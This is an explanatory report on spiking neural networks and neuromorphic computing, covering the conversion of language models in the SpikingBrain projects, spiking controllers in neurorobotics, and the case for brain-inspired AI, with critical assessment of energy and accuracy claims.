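STDP uses only the activity of the two neurons a synapse connects, and e-prop adds the error. The error can reach each neuron through fixed random connections, a method Etter describes in conventional networks as feedback alignment. The forward weights adjust until the scrambled error pushes them in a useful direction. Brains may combine local and global signals in a related way. Etter thinks dopamine is unlikely to be the main source of corrections to individual synapses, but that such a global signal could help switch learning on and determine whether a synapse strengthens or weakens.

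Every quantity in the rule is available as the network runs, so e-prop can work on a chip during use. Charlotte Frenkel and Giacomo Indiveri demonstrated this in 2022 with ReckOn, a small chip that learns with a simplified version of e-prop. The rule is an approximation because it includes a spike's direct effect on the output but ignores later effects that pass through other neurons. It also needs a target or a reward to calculate the error, and a device in use may not have either.

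### Converting a trained network

The fourth method trains a conventional network with ordinary backpropagation and then replaces its activations with spikes. In the simplest version, the number of spikes represents each activation's value. Since T steps allow T + 1 counts, a b-bit value requires T = 2ᵇ − 1 steps, which is 255 for 8 bits.

A code that uses the position of each spike is much shorter. Simeone points out that T steps can then carry up to T bits, because the spikes can spell out a binary number:

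value = Σₜ 2^(t−1) sₜ

The number 5 (101 in binary) becomes a spike, a gap and another spike, and an 8-bit value takes eight steps. But the receiving circuit has to give each step twice the weight of the one before. Conventional "bit-serial" circuits also process integers one binary digit at a time, so little about a network that uses this code is specific to spikes.

The converted network can run on a spiking chip. The conversion happens beforehand, and the weights then stay fixed unless the chip also uses a learning rule such as STDP or e-prop.

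### SpikingBrain

*SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) is the largest demonstration of conversion, by the Chinese Academy of Sciences and partners including the chip company MetaX. The team used Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available language model with about 7 billion weights, to make two models with 7 billion and 76 billion weights.

The main change was to attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates the tokens (words or word fragments) of a text to one another. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. SpikingBrain-7B alternates between two cheaper kinds. Half its layers look back only about 4,000 tokens. The other half use linear attention, which compresses everything so far into a table S of fixed size:

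Sₜ = gₜ Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜ

Here kₜvₜ is the new token's contribution and gₜ makes older contents fade. The table takes up the same memory however long the text is. It resembles the voltage of a leaky neuron.

For the 76B model, the team made 16 copies of some of the original model's processing blocks to serve as "experts". For each token, the model uses one of these experts and a shared one, so only about 12 billion weights are active at once. It also keeps four layers of ordinary attention.

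The team then converted activations to spikes with the rule

n = round(x / V), where V = mean(|x|) / k

The neuron converts each activation into a number of spikes using a threshold, which is normally a third of the average size of the activations. If the average size is 0.6, the threshold is 0.2, so an activation of 1.0 gives five spikes and one of 0.05 gives none. Negative activations give negative spikes. The neuron has no leak, because Pan and colleagues found that the usual dynamics made training large models harder and less stable. It therefore lacks the sensitivity to timing that a leak provides.

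Conversion took about 150 billion tokens of further training on hundreds of MetaX C550 GPUs. The team estimates that this is about 98% less than the roughly 10 trillion tokens typically needed to train from scratch, but the estimate leaves out the 18 trillion tokens already used to train Qwen2.5. The run showed that a model of this size can train for more than two weeks without interruption on non-Nvidia hardware. But MetaX's chips are ordinary GPUs, so the run provides no evidence about neuromorphic hardware.

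The table gives the scores before the team added spikes. The source model's scores appear in a separate column for each SpikingBrain model because the team used different testing software for each. MMLU, CMMLU and C-Eval are exams covering many subjects, the last two in Chinese. ARC-C has science questions and HellaSwag tests common sense.

| Test | SpikingBrain-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | SpikingBrain-76B | Qwen2.5-7B |
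|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.8 | 74.2 | 73.6 | 75.3 |
| CMMLU | 71.6 | 81.7 | 78.8 | 81.5 |
| C-Eval | 69.8 | 81.6 | 78.9 | 81.7 |
| ARC-C | 43.3 | 44.0 | 42.0 | 43.6 |
| HellaSwag | 70.9 | 72.8 | 73.3 | 73.4 |

The 76B model has about ten times as many weights as its source but scores below it on all five tests. Spikes and 8-bit weights together lowered the average on a set of seven tests from 70.0 to 68.8 for the 7B model and from 73.0 to 71.3 for the 76B model. The whole process reduced the models' ability to follow instructions far more. On IFEval, which tests this ability, their chat versions scored 42.7 and 49.7, compared with 73.2 for the chat version of Qwen2.5.

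### Where SpikingBrain's speed comes from

SpikingBrain's best-known result is its speed on long texts. With an input of a million tokens on 32 Nvidia H100 GPUs, the 7B model produced its first token in 1.05 seconds, 26.5 times faster than Qwen2.5-7B. The often-quoted speed-up of more than 100 times is an extrapolation to four million tokens, because the team lacked the resources to run Qwen2.5 at that length.

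An experiment on a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, shows which of the changes mattered. Pan and colleagues added them separately and together, then measured the MMLU score and the time to the first token for a 128,000-token text.

| Change | MMLU | Time to first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8 | 12.6 seconds |
| Cheaper attention | 56.1 | 4.7 seconds |
| Experts | 61.9 | 14.2 seconds |
| Spikes | 61.2 | 12.6 seconds |
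| All three | 55.0 | 5.1 seconds |

The speed comes from attention that needs less computation, not from the spikes. A GPU handles the spikes as ordinary integers, so the team treated the times with and without them as identical. Mistral-7B, a conventional model that also limits how far back its attention reaches, was about as fast as SpikingBrain-7B. On one MetaX GPU, Mistral-7B took 11.9 seconds to process 128,000 tokens and write a short reply, while SpikingBrain-7B took 12.0 seconds and Qwen2.5-7B took 45.1.

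The more efficient attention also accounts for most of the lost accuracy, and it weakens the model's memory. When the team hid a fact in a text of 8,000 tokens, the unchanged small model retrieved it 98% of the time, and the version with more efficient attention 44%. More training may narrow this gap. Pan and colleagues point to commercial models that combine ordinary and linear attention and retrieve facts about as well as conventional ones.

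The spikes are meant to lower energy use, but so far this saving is theoretical. In a window of three time steps, about 69% of the possible spike positions in SpikingBrain-7B are empty. Each activation produces 1.13 spikes on average, so at 0.03 picojoules per 8-bit addition, Pan and colleagues estimate that each connection uses 0.034 picojoules. That is about 43 times less than 16-bit floating-point arithmetic and 6.8 times less than 8-bit integer arithmetic. However, a sum over thousands of inputs needs a running total wider than 8 bits. If both the spiking and 8-bit integer methods use 32-bit additions, which Horowitz lists at 0.1 picojoules each, the advantage over 8-bit integers falls to about 2.7 times. The estimate also leaves out the energy used by the circuits that detect and route spikes, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge. They add that memory delivers data in blocks, so a chip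 may have to fetch the weights of silent neurons anyway.

### SpikingBrain2.0

For the next version, described in *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3-4B into a language model with 5 billion weights, and the related Qwen3-VL-4B into one that also handles images. They switched to Nvidia A100 GPUs and used fewer than 7,000 GPU-hours to train both models.

Of the language model's 36 layers, 26 use an improved linear attention, nine apply exact attention to only the most relevant blocks of text, and the last keeps ordinary attention. To decide which layers needed exact attention, the team replaced them one at a time and measured how far the scores fell. They then trained the converted model to imitate the original's outputs. After 3 billion tokens, it had recovered 96.4% of the original's MMLU score. Training before fine-tuning took 14 billion tokens, less than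 a tenth of what the first version used.

After general fine-tuning, the language model scored 69.1 on MMLU, against 72.5 for its source model. The gap was larger in mathematics (52.3 against 72.3 on the MATH test) and programming (71.3 against 86.6 on HumanEval). The version for images scored 50.3 on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with pictures, against 55.8 for its source model.

Given an input of four million tokens, SpikingBrain2.0 produced its first token 10.13 times faster than Qwen3-4B, and this time the team measured both models. The speed-up is smaller than the one extrapolated for the first version, which isn't surprising because SpikingBrain2.0 does more exact attention. With shorter inputs, it can be slower than its source model, Qwen3-4B. After a prompt of 128,000 tokens, it took 9.0 milliseconds to generate each further token, compared with 6.3 milliseconds for Qwen3-4B.

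Its spike trains are 64% empty, and the 8-bit form that the team expands into spikes lowered average scores by only 0.7%. Pan and colleagues also simulated a circuit they designed for the spikes. It took up 70.6% less area than an 8-bit integer design and drew 46.5% less power at 500 megahertz. This is better evidence than a count of operations, but lower power doesn't necessarily mean lower energy use. The circuit processes the seven steps of each spike train one after another, so a calculation could take seven times as many clock cycles as in the integer design, in which case it would use more energy in total.

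### What a converted model inherits

Both projects' results suggest that a converted model gets most of its abilities from the model it came from. The later project's model recovered nearly all of its source's general knowledge with a tiny fraction of the original training data, which would hardly be possible if it had to relearn that knowledge. The label "brain-inspired" therefore gives little reason to expect new capabilities from a converted model, and the source model's test results are a better guide to what it can do.

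They are a less reliable guide to what the model will lose. SpikingBrain2.0 lost a few points on general knowledge but far more on hard reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, its reasoning version scored 33%, while Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the reasoning model of the same family, scored 77%. Further training with Qwen3-4B-Thinking as a teacher raised the score to 47%. Pan and colleagues mainly blame a shortage of equally difficult problems in their training data, which would mean the loss came from the retraining and not from the spikes. These results don't show what a spiking network of the same size could learn from scratch.

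### Whether mainstream AI is becoming neuromorphic

Simeone argues that mainstream AI is converging with neuromorphic computing and has adopted several of its principles. Large language models can now run with 4-bit activations, which are closer to the single bit of a spike. State-space models, which are among the best at processing sequences, carry an internal state from one token to the next, as a neuron carries its voltage. Sparse attention skips most comparisons between tokens, much as an event-driven chip skips silent neurons. Simeone explains the convergence by arguing that any efficient system has to use the structure of its data over time and avoid unnecessary work.

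He also describes a change in how neuromorphic research uses time steps. Earlier spiking networks mostly spent them on a single item, such as an image. Newer ones also use their internal state to combine information across a sequence, with one step for each token. When they do this, the time steps follow the order of the text, so the network doesn't need extra steps to represent a value.

This argument is hard to test because its definition of "neuromorphic" is loose. Simeone calls a processing element neuromorphic if it has some or all of three features: discrete outputs, an internal state that lasts over time, and a reset after each spike. A 4-bit language model qualifies because its outputs are discrete, even if its designers took no inspiration from the brain. The argument would be stronger if mainstream models were acquiring all three features together.

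The argument would be weaker if the similar designs had separate origins. State-space models take their mathematics from control engineering, and developers reduce precision mainly to save memory and time. Simeone himself observes that neuromorphic research has remained relatively separate from mainstream AI, which makes it more likely that the two fields solved the same problem independently than that one borrowed from the other. SpikingBrain2.0 is a similar case, since its developers used test scores to choose which layers kept exact attention. They compare the resulting memory to the interaction between the hippocampus and the neocortex, but the design would be the same without the comparison.

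Mainstream AI has made little use of two principles on Simeone's own list, analogue computing in memory and local learning rules, and still depends on backpropagation. A return to full attention or higher precision in the best models would also count against convergence, and SpikingBrain's retrieval results show why developers might want full attention. On present evidence, the fields share a growing set of techniques for efficiency, but the claim that mainstream AI got them from neuroscience is much less well supported.

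### Where spiking systems lead and trail

The clearest advantage of spiking systems is their low energy use on small tasks. Simeone collects results in which Intel's Loihi chip matched the accuracy of conventional networks on GPUs while using about 109 times less energy to detect keywords in speech and 100 times less to classify small CIFAR-10 images. For image segmentation, which assigns each part of a picture to an object, the advantage was only twofold. Loihi's advantage on such tasks would be smaller against a low-power conventional chip, since GPUs work best with large batches.

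Another strength is learning during use. STDP and e-prop can adjust a chip's weights as data arrives, but the device's behaviour may then drift from what its makers tested.

Spiking systems trail conventional ones in language and reasoning. The SpikingBrain models score below the small conventional models they were derived from on most tests, with the widest gaps in instruction following and hard mathematics. The energy advantage of spiking language models is also less certain than Loihi's. Simeone lists savings of 2 to 32 times, but these are estimates based on counting operations. SpikingBrain2.0's developers made a separate version without spikes for ordinary GPUs, using 8-bit floating-point numbers, because neuromorphic hardware is not yet widely available.

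## How neurorobotics joins brain models to bodies

Neurorobotics depends on a closed loop between a model of a nervous system and a body. In *Ethical and Social Aspects of Neurorobotics*, Aicardi, Akintoye and colleagues (2020) describe the loop as the agent acting on its environment, the environment reacting and the agent perceiving the reaction.

### One cycle of the loop

*Towards bio-inspired visual navigation* (Jiang, Zhou and Fang, 2026) describes a small drone that uses an event camera to find its way around obstacles to a target. An ordinary camera records whole pictures at fixed intervals, but in an event camera each pixel works independently and sends a signal, called an event, only when the brightness there changes by more than a set proportion. Each event records the pixel's position, the time, and whether the light became brighter or darker. According to *Autonomous Navigation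 at the Nano-Scale* (2026), these cameras can time changes to within microseconds, and at least one model needs only milliwatts of power.

A spiking network on the drone uses the events to estimate how far away things are. The system combines this estimate with the drone's velocity, its acceleration and the direction of the target. These are ordinary numbers, so the system has to encode them as spikes before the navigation network can use them. Each number x goes to a group of input neurons, each with its own preferred value μ. A neuron's input is

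I = e^(−(x − μ)²/2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly the input falls as x moves away from the preferred value. Suppose x is 0.3, σ is 0.3, and the neurons add up their input without a leak until they reach a threshold of 1. Over five time steps, a neuron that prefers 0.5 fires four times, one that prefers 0 fires three times, and one that prefers 1 never fires. Together, the group can represent 0.3 more precisely than a single neuron could in five steps.

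The spikes then pass through a network of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The system decodes the output neurons' firing rates using learned weighted sums, which give a nearby point to fly to and the drone's velocity and acceleration on arrival. Conventional software plans a smooth path to that point, and the flight controller controls the motors. As the drone moves, obstacles shift across the camera's view, which produces new events and starts the next cycle.

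The loop can have effects that are easy to miss. In simulated tests, the drone reached all 48 targets when its top speed was 2 metres per second, but only 45 when it was 0.5. Jiang and colleagues explain that slow flight produces fewer events from distant objects, so the depth estimates get worse and the drone avoids obstacles too late. The difference of three targets is small, but a conventional network with the same input also did worst at the lowest speed. Testing the vision network only on recordings from fast flights would not have revealed the problem.

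### A robot that turns towards light

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described much simpler robots in the 1980s, and one of them makes it easier to separate the effects of the network from those of the body. It has a light sensor on each side at the front and a motor for each of its two wheels. Each sensor drives a neuron that fires faster in brighter light, and the neuron's connection crosses to the motor on the opposite side. Suppose that wheel speed is proportional to firing rate, a scheme that *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing* describes for robots controlled by living neurons. Then

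left wheel speed = k × s_R

right wheel speed = k × s_L

turning rate = k(s_L − s_R)/d

where s_L and s_R are the firing rates on the left and right, k is the strength of both connections, and d is the distance between the wheels. A positive turning rate means a turn to the left.

If a lamp stands to the left, the left neuron might fire 60 times a second and the right neuron 40 times. If k is 0.2 centimetres per spike and the wheels are 10 centimetres apart, the right wheel runs at 12 centimetres per second and the left at 8. The robot therefore turns left at 0.4 radians per second, or about 23 degrees per second. As it comes to face the lamp, the rates become equal and it drives straight. Both rates also rise as it gets closer, so it speeds up and hits the lamp.

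Changes to the body or surroundings alter this behaviour even if the network stays the same. With the wheels 20 centimetres apart, the robot turns half as fast and may miss the lamp. If the right motor delivers only 80% of its normal speed, the robot drives straight when s_R is 80% of s_L, so it keeps the lamp to its left and curves in towards it. Swapping the two sensors makes the robot turn away from the light. A mirror can draw it away from the lamp, and a pane of glass can stop it indefinitely because the network cannot detect a lack of progress.

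This network has only two connections, of equal strength, but nobody could tell from a complete diagram of it whether the robot would reach a lamp.

### Better robots and better theories

Neurorobotics aims to improve robots and to help neuroscientists study how a brain model behaves when it receives realistic input from a body. Aicardi and colleagues, writing within the Human Brain Project, point out that conventional robots move stiffly and adapt poorly to changing conditions, and they hope that models of nervous systems will help. *Neurorobots as a Means Toward Neuroethology and Explainable AI* notes that a robot's actions are repeatable and its controller is reprogrammable. Researchers can therefore change one connection and run the same trial again, which is rarely possible with an animal.

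Success at building a capable robot is weak evidence of success at modelling an animal's brain, and the reverse is also true. A robot that walks well shows that its controller is sufficient for walking with that body, but the animal may use a different circuit. An accurate model can also make a robot perform poorly. For example, Aicardi and colleagues suggest using simulated bodies to study Parkinson's disease, and an accurate model of the disease should make the body move badly.

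### Salamander robots

Work on walking and swimming shows that robots are useful as tests but limited in what they can prove. Many animals move with the help of a central pattern generator, a group of neurons that can produce a rhythm without rhythmic input. The roboticist Auke Ijspeert and his colleagues study the salamander because its spinal cord has to produce both fish-like swimming and four-legged walking.

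*Bionic Multi-Legged Robots with Flexible Bodies* describes the controller of their first salamander robot. It has 16 oscillators for the body, in two chains, and four for the limbs. The oscillators stand for groups of neurons and don't produce individual spikes. In a simplified form, each one follows

dθᵢ/dt = 2πf + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ − φᵢⱼ)

where θᵢ is oscillator i's position in its cycle, f is its own frequency, wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from oscillator j, and φᵢⱼ is the phase difference that the connection tends to produce. If j gets further ahead than φᵢⱼ, the sine is positive and i speeds up. If each segment of the body is 45 degrees behind the one in front, eight segments form one complete wave, which travels towards the tail and pushes the robot through the water.

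Two signals, one for each side, represent commands from the brainstem. An operator can adjust the robot's speed, direction and gait by changing them. In the original model, which Ijspeert's group published in 2007, a weak drive activates the limb oscillators, which hold the body to a slow walking rhythm. A stronger drive takes the limb oscillators beyond their working range, so they stop and the body starts to swim without a separate command.

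Later work added feedback from the body. *Reproducing Five Motor Behaviors in a Salamander Robot With Virtual Muscles* connects a similar circuit to a simulated salamander whose virtual muscles respond to local signals about the body's position. The model reproduced swimming, struggling, stepping underwater, and stepping forwards and backwards on land, and the team confirmed the main results on a robot. The model also reproduced features of recordings from isolated spinal cords, including spontaneous switches between slow and fast rhythms. This is stronger evidence for the model than the movements alone, because the recordings test the circuit without the body.

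Still, other circuits could explain the same movements. The editorial *Biological and Robotic Inter-Limb Coordination* describes another controller that reproduces several of the salamander's walking patterns. It has no direct coupling between the legs and instead coordinates them through four feedback rules, which link limbs to limbs, limbs to the body, the body to limbs, and the body to itself. To find out which design is closer to the animal, researchers would need an experiment in which the two would behave differently, such as cutting a particular connection or blocking feedback from a limb.

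More detailed models could make such predictions more specific. *Balancing central control and sensory feedback produces adaptable and robust locomotor patterns* replaces the abstract oscillators with spiking neurons in a simulated body. The model moves reliably only when neither the central rhythm nor the sensory feedback dominates. Salamanders can regrow damaged spinal circuits, so a good model might help explain how they recover movement after an injury.

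### Brain models in simulated bodies

Large brain models often run too slowly to control a physical robot, which can't pause while the model computes its next command. The Neurorobotics Platform, software from the Human Brain Project, avoids this problem by simulating the body as well. *Connecting Artificial Brains to Robots in a Comprehensive Simulation Framework* introduced the platform's first release and explained that tools existed for simulating brains and for simulating robots, but none made it easy to connect the two.

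*Deploying and Optimizing Embodied Simulations of Large-Scale Spiking Neural Networks* describes how the platform connects a brain model to a simulated body. The program Gazebo simulates the body and its surroundings. The brain model runs in separate software, such as NEST, or on the neuromorphic machine SpiNNaker. Short programs called transfer functions turn sensor readings into input for neurons, and spikes into commands for motors or muscles. The Closed-Loop Engine coordinates the simulators. If the brain model needs a minute to compute one second of activity, the body simulation can also take a minute to compute that second.

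*Experimental and Computational Study on Motor Control and Recovery After Stroke* uses the platform to connect a model of the spinal cord to a virtual rodent with bones and muscles. The model's spikes activate the muscles, and the muscles' lengths determine the next input to the neurons. El Filali, Feng and colleagues cite another team that used the platform to develop a spiking controller for a snake-like robot with an event camera.

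The platform can simulate millions of neurons and billions of synapses when NEST runs on a supercomputer, according to *Linking Brain Structure, Activity, and Cognitive Function through Computation*. But the transfer functions are also part of the controller. If a researcher's code already turns a camera image into the direction of an object, the brain model doesn't have to compute it, and successful behaviour is weaker evidence about the model. Errors in the simulated friction or muscles can also make a brain model look better or worse than it is.

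### Event cameras and neuromorphic controllers

Physical robots need controllers that react as fast as their surroundings change. Event cameras and neuromorphic chips are well suited to this in principle, because they do little when nothing changes and can respond quickly when something does. Jiang and colleagues ran their drone's navigation network on Intel's Loihi chip and compared it with a conventional network on a Jetson Orin NX, a small Nvidia computer for robots. In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Robot Control with Intel's Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Hardware*, Stewart, Leontie and colleagues (2025) used the newer Loihi 2 to steer a simulated Astrobee, a robot that floats inside the International Space Station.

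In *Spiking Neural Network Control of a Flapping-Wing Robot on Resource-Constrained Hardware*, El Filali, Feng and colleagues (2026) flew a 26-gram robot butterfly using spiking networks that ran on an ordinary microcontroller, which costs about $5. In *The More the Merrier*, Eames, Kannan and colleagues (2026) programmed Loihi 2 to help a robot arm find the right socket and insert a plug.

In the table, the spiking controller's result comes first, followed by the conventional network's where the team reported one.

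| Experiment | Task result | Speed | Energy or power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, drone | 45–48 of 48 simulated flights, against 45–47 | 172 decisions per second, against 649–805 | 0.81 millijoules per decision, against 3.02–6.55 |
| Stewart and colleagues, simulated space robot | 40 cm from a random target, against 6 cm | 4.3 milliseconds per decision, against 4.9 | 13 millijoules per decision, against 217 |
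| El Filali and colleagues, butterfly | Typical pitch error of 6.3 degrees | 0.68 milliseconds per decision, against 1.06 | 27 milliwatts, against 33 |
| Eames and colleagues, arm | 70% of real insertions | 88 milliseconds per step | 0.88 watts |

The drone provides the best evidence that a spiking controller can match a conventional one on a useful task. In real flights, it reached its target in seven of ten attempts indoors and nine of ten outdoors. However, Loihi ran only the navigation network, and did so on the ground. The chip couldn't connect directly to the drone's computer, so the two communicated wirelessly through a separate machine. The vision network ran on the Jetson, and the drone used an ordinary camera to work out its position.

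Jiang and colleagues estimate that the spiking vision network would use a fifth of the energy of its conventional version. Both versions need about 563 million operations, so the whole saving comes from the standard energy values assumed for each 32-bit operation. If the conventional network used 8-bit integers, it would need about 0.17 millijoules, a third of the 0.51 estimated for the spiking network.

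In the Astrobee experiment, Loihi 2 saved energy but was much less accurate. When the robot had to move half a metre in a straight line, Loihi 2 left it 20 centimetres from the target, compared with 2 centimetres for the conventional network. Stewart and colleagues had converted that network to a form in which a neuron sends a message only when its value has changed by more than a threshold. This saves energy but may suppress the small corrections a robot needs near its target. The energy comparison favours Loihi 2, because the conventional network had only about 5,000 weights and ran on a large workstation GPU, which the simulator required. About two-thirds of the GPU's energy was idle consumption. The real Astrobee's embedded processor, on which an earlier version of the controller had worked, would be a more useful comparison.

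Such a loss isn't inevitable. *Neuromorphic Attitude Estimation and Control* (2024) reports that a spiking network flew a tiny quadrotor with an average error of 3.0 degrees, against 2.7 for the regular flight software. Energy savings may also grow with the size of the network. In *Neural reservoir control of a soft bio-hybrid arm* (2025), energy use rose in proportion to the number of neurons on Loihi, but with its square on a conventional processor. The largest network that fitted on the chip had 2,048 neurons.

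The butterfly shows that spikes can save some energy without a special chip. Its software skips connections that carry no spike, and without this step the spiking network was only about as fast as the conventional one. El Filali and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't optimize the conventional network in the same way or test a low-precision version. Both networks replaced a PID controller, a short formula that corrects for the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The spiking network learned to fly by imitating this formula, so a fair test of its practical value would include the formula's energy use.

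The robotic butterfly also shows how much a simple rhythm generator can help. In one version, the network produced the complete wing movement, and its commands became irregular when the wings beat at frequencies outside its training. In the version that flew, a sine wave moved the wings and the network only shifted their average angle. This made the robot more dependable, but it provides little evidence about a butterfly's nervous system.

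Eames and colleagues put the largest variety of brain-like parts on a chip. Their network of about 30,000 neurons includes an attention mechanism, a memory for sockets it has already checked, and a group of neurons that controls when it moves to the next stage. An event camera detects almost nothing when the view is still, so a small motor shakes it about 100 times a second, as tiny tremors shake the human eye. The 88 milliseconds reported for the chip covers only one step. With recorded data, the network took 5 to 6 seconds to classify a socket, and another 4 to 5 seconds to shift attention if the socket was wrong.

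On the real arm, most of the network ran in simulation on a conventional computer, and an older Loihi chip handled the final insertion. The team had to adjust 104 settings, largely by trial and error. The software that places the network on Loihi 2 can arrange identical code differently from one run to the next. This slightly changes when spikes arrive, which is harmless in most networks but changed the timing of later stages in this one. Engineers therefore can't assume that the same connections and weights will behave identically each time they load them.

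These four experiments are more ambitious than most. In a survey cited by El Filali and colleagues, fewer than 30% of studies of robots that learn with spiking networks included real-time tests.

### Living neurons as controllers

Some researchers use living neurons instead of a brain model. They grow cells from rodents or from human stem cells on an array of electrodes, which can stimulate the cells and record their spikes. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* traces the idea to the neuroengineer Steve Potter and his colleagues, who connected a culture to a simulated animal. Later cultures controlled the pitch and roll of a simulated aircraft, and others controlled physical robots. In DishBrain, cultured neurons play a simple computer game. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* compares DishBrain with conventional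 learning programs.

It's unclear whether these systems count as neurorobotics. They have a closed loop, since the cells' activity changes the stimulation they receive next, but Aicardi and colleagues define the field by its neural models. A culture isn't a model, because nobody designed its connections and they don't represent a theory that the robot could test. Including cultures makes sense if the loop is the essential feature, but they lack one of a neurorobot's main advantages, because researchers can't restore a culture to an earlier state and repeat a trial.

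It can also be hard to tell how much the neurons contribute. *Opportunities and Challenges of Brain-on-a-Chip Interfaces* describes MEART, a drawing arm controlled by cultured neurons. A computer compared the arm's movement with the desired one and adjusted the stimulation, so part of the control came from conventional software. *Non-genetic neuromodulation with graphene optoelectronic actuators* connects a four-legged robot to a brain organoid, a small clump of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. A laser sensor detects an obstacle about 25 centimetres away, and the system then stimulates the organoid with a preset pattern of light, so conventional equipment has already recognized the obstacle before the organoid is stimulated. To measure the organoid's contribution, researchers could replace its response with random or prerecorded spikes and see how much worse the robot performs.

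There is some evidence that organoids can learn. *Organoid Brain‐Machine‐Interface Devices for Central Nervous System Repair* cites an experiment in which they showed goal-directed learning while balancing a simulated pole on a cart. But *Neuromorphic Devices and Computing for Sensing, Memory, and Control* states that the field as a whole still has work to do to achieve measurable learning, and that culture quality and the reproducibility of results remain problems.

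### Comparison with vision-language-action models

The main conventional alternative is a vision-language-action model, which extends a pretrained vision and language model to produce robot movements. It can use knowledge from its original training to interpret instructions. *NeuroVLA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that contains such a model. In the same scene, the model focuses on a bottle when told to put the bottle on a cabinet, and on a drawer handle when told to open the drawer. None of the four controllers in the table can interpret instructions this way. The arm accepts a choice of socket, but only from four fixed options.

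Small spiking controllers can run on hardware that is too small for these models. The butterfly's microcontroller has 512 kilobytes of memory, while a vision-language-action model typically has billions of weights. Small controllers can also respond faster. In *NeuroVLA*, the large model takes more than 200 milliseconds to process a scene, which is slow for a robot arm that has just hit something. A small conventional network would have the same advantages, though, so they don't depend on spikes.

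Guo and colleagues combined the two approaches. A large model plans the movement, a second network adjusts the plan according to the robot's joints and the forces on it, and a small spiking network produces the final commands. After an unexpected collision, the robot began to withdraw in under 50 milliseconds and recovered in 54.8% of trials. Four conventional vision-language-action models, including OpenVLA, never recovered.

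The force sensor probably explains more of the gap than the spiking network does. The combined system received force readings more than 200 times a second, while the model it replaced relied mainly on vision and kept pushing along the blocked path. Guo and colleagues propose varying the feedback rate and the spiking network separately to measure how much each contributes. They also acknowledge that a 54.8% recovery rate does not guarantee safety and that their results don't cover all models of this type.

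The spiking part of this system used about 0.4 watts on a reprogrammable chip, but that figure excludes the planner and the second network, which still needed a GPU. *Spike-driven Vision-Language-Action Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses spiking networks to encode the images and instructions as well as to produce the movements. If that design works on neuromorphic hardware, it could reduce the energy used by the planner, the most demanding part of the system.

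## The argument that understanding the brain will speed up AI

Spiking systems mostly trail conventional ones today, so supporters of brain-inspired AI rest their hopes on what neuroscience has yet to contribute. Their argument has five premises, which they seldom state separately:

1. Brains have abilities that machines lack. They run on about 20 watts, learn from a few examples and keep learning throughout life.
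2. These abilities come from principles that researchers can find.
3. Neuroscience is finding them fast enough to matter.
4. The principles also work outside biology.
5. Using them is quicker than improving present methods.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all five were true would be about 33% (0.8⁵).

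### The case for NeuroAI

In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation held a workshop for about seventy people from neuroscience, AI and robotics. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) reported the discussions in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, and Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) used them to make a more pointed argument in a second paper with the same main title. Both papers use "NeuroAI" to mean AI informed by neuroscience.

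Zador and colleagues argue that nearly all investment in AI goes into one architecture, the transformer, trained on huge fixed datasets and run on GPUs. They think more scale is unlikely to fix three weaknesses: AI can't act in the physical world, doesn't learn as animals do, and wastes energy and data. Their remedies include designing a robot's body and controller together, training machines to predict the results of their own actions, and giving them memories that work at different speeds.

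They also want layered control, and their example is the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head moves. It takes about 10 milliseconds, which is too fast to involve the cortex. When someone puts on new glasses, the reflex is slightly wrong, so the image slips across the retina. The cerebellum detects the slip, corrects the reflex over hours or days, and passes the correction to a faster circuit. A robot built this way could adapt slowly and still react immediately.

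Fellous and colleagues go further and suggest that a body is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. They reason that humans and animals are the only agreed examples of intelligence, and all of them have bodies. This is weak evidence, because humans and animals also share other traits that may not be necessary for intelligence, such as being made of living cells.

The criticism about investment is broadly right. The Tom's Hardware report *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* puts the four companies' planned capital spending 77% above the previous year's. The description of the technology is less accurate, since developers also train models with reinforcement learning and some have replaced part of the transformer's attention with mechanisms that need less computation. It is also doubtful that the major architectures came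 from academic research and that industry only scaled them, as Zador and colleagues claim. Yann LeCun developed his convolutional networks at Bell Labs, and a team mostly from Google introduced the transformer.

Relying on one design is risky even if it's the best available, which is a good reason to fund alternatives. Zador and colleagues present their programme largely as this kind of insurance, useful whether current methods stall in three years or fifteen. However, such insurance can be worth funding even if it never speeds up AI.

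### Which gaps remain in 2026

The size of the energy gap between AI and the brain depends on what one counts. Zador and colleagues estimate that training a leading language model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years, so one training run uses as much energy as 14,000 brains growing to adulthood. But the model is trained once for all its users. If 100 million people use it, each person's share of the training energy is half a kilowatt-hour, roughly what a brain uses in a day. Running the model takes further energy, and whether neuromorphic chips would reduce it depends heavily on the task.

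Comparisons of how many examples brains and machines need are harder to interpret, because brains don't start from nothing. Zador and colleagues contrast a child, who learns to recognise dogs from a handful of examples, with language models, which need almost the whole internet. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) describes evolution as a form of pre-training, and Zador and colleagues make much the same point about the genome. It would be fairer to compare the child with a trained model that is given something new.

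ARC-AGI-3 makes roughly this comparison by putting players in unfamiliar interactive environments and leaving them to work out the rules. People can solve all the environments, while the best AI model scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting models to the test. It scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the information available to it while it works.

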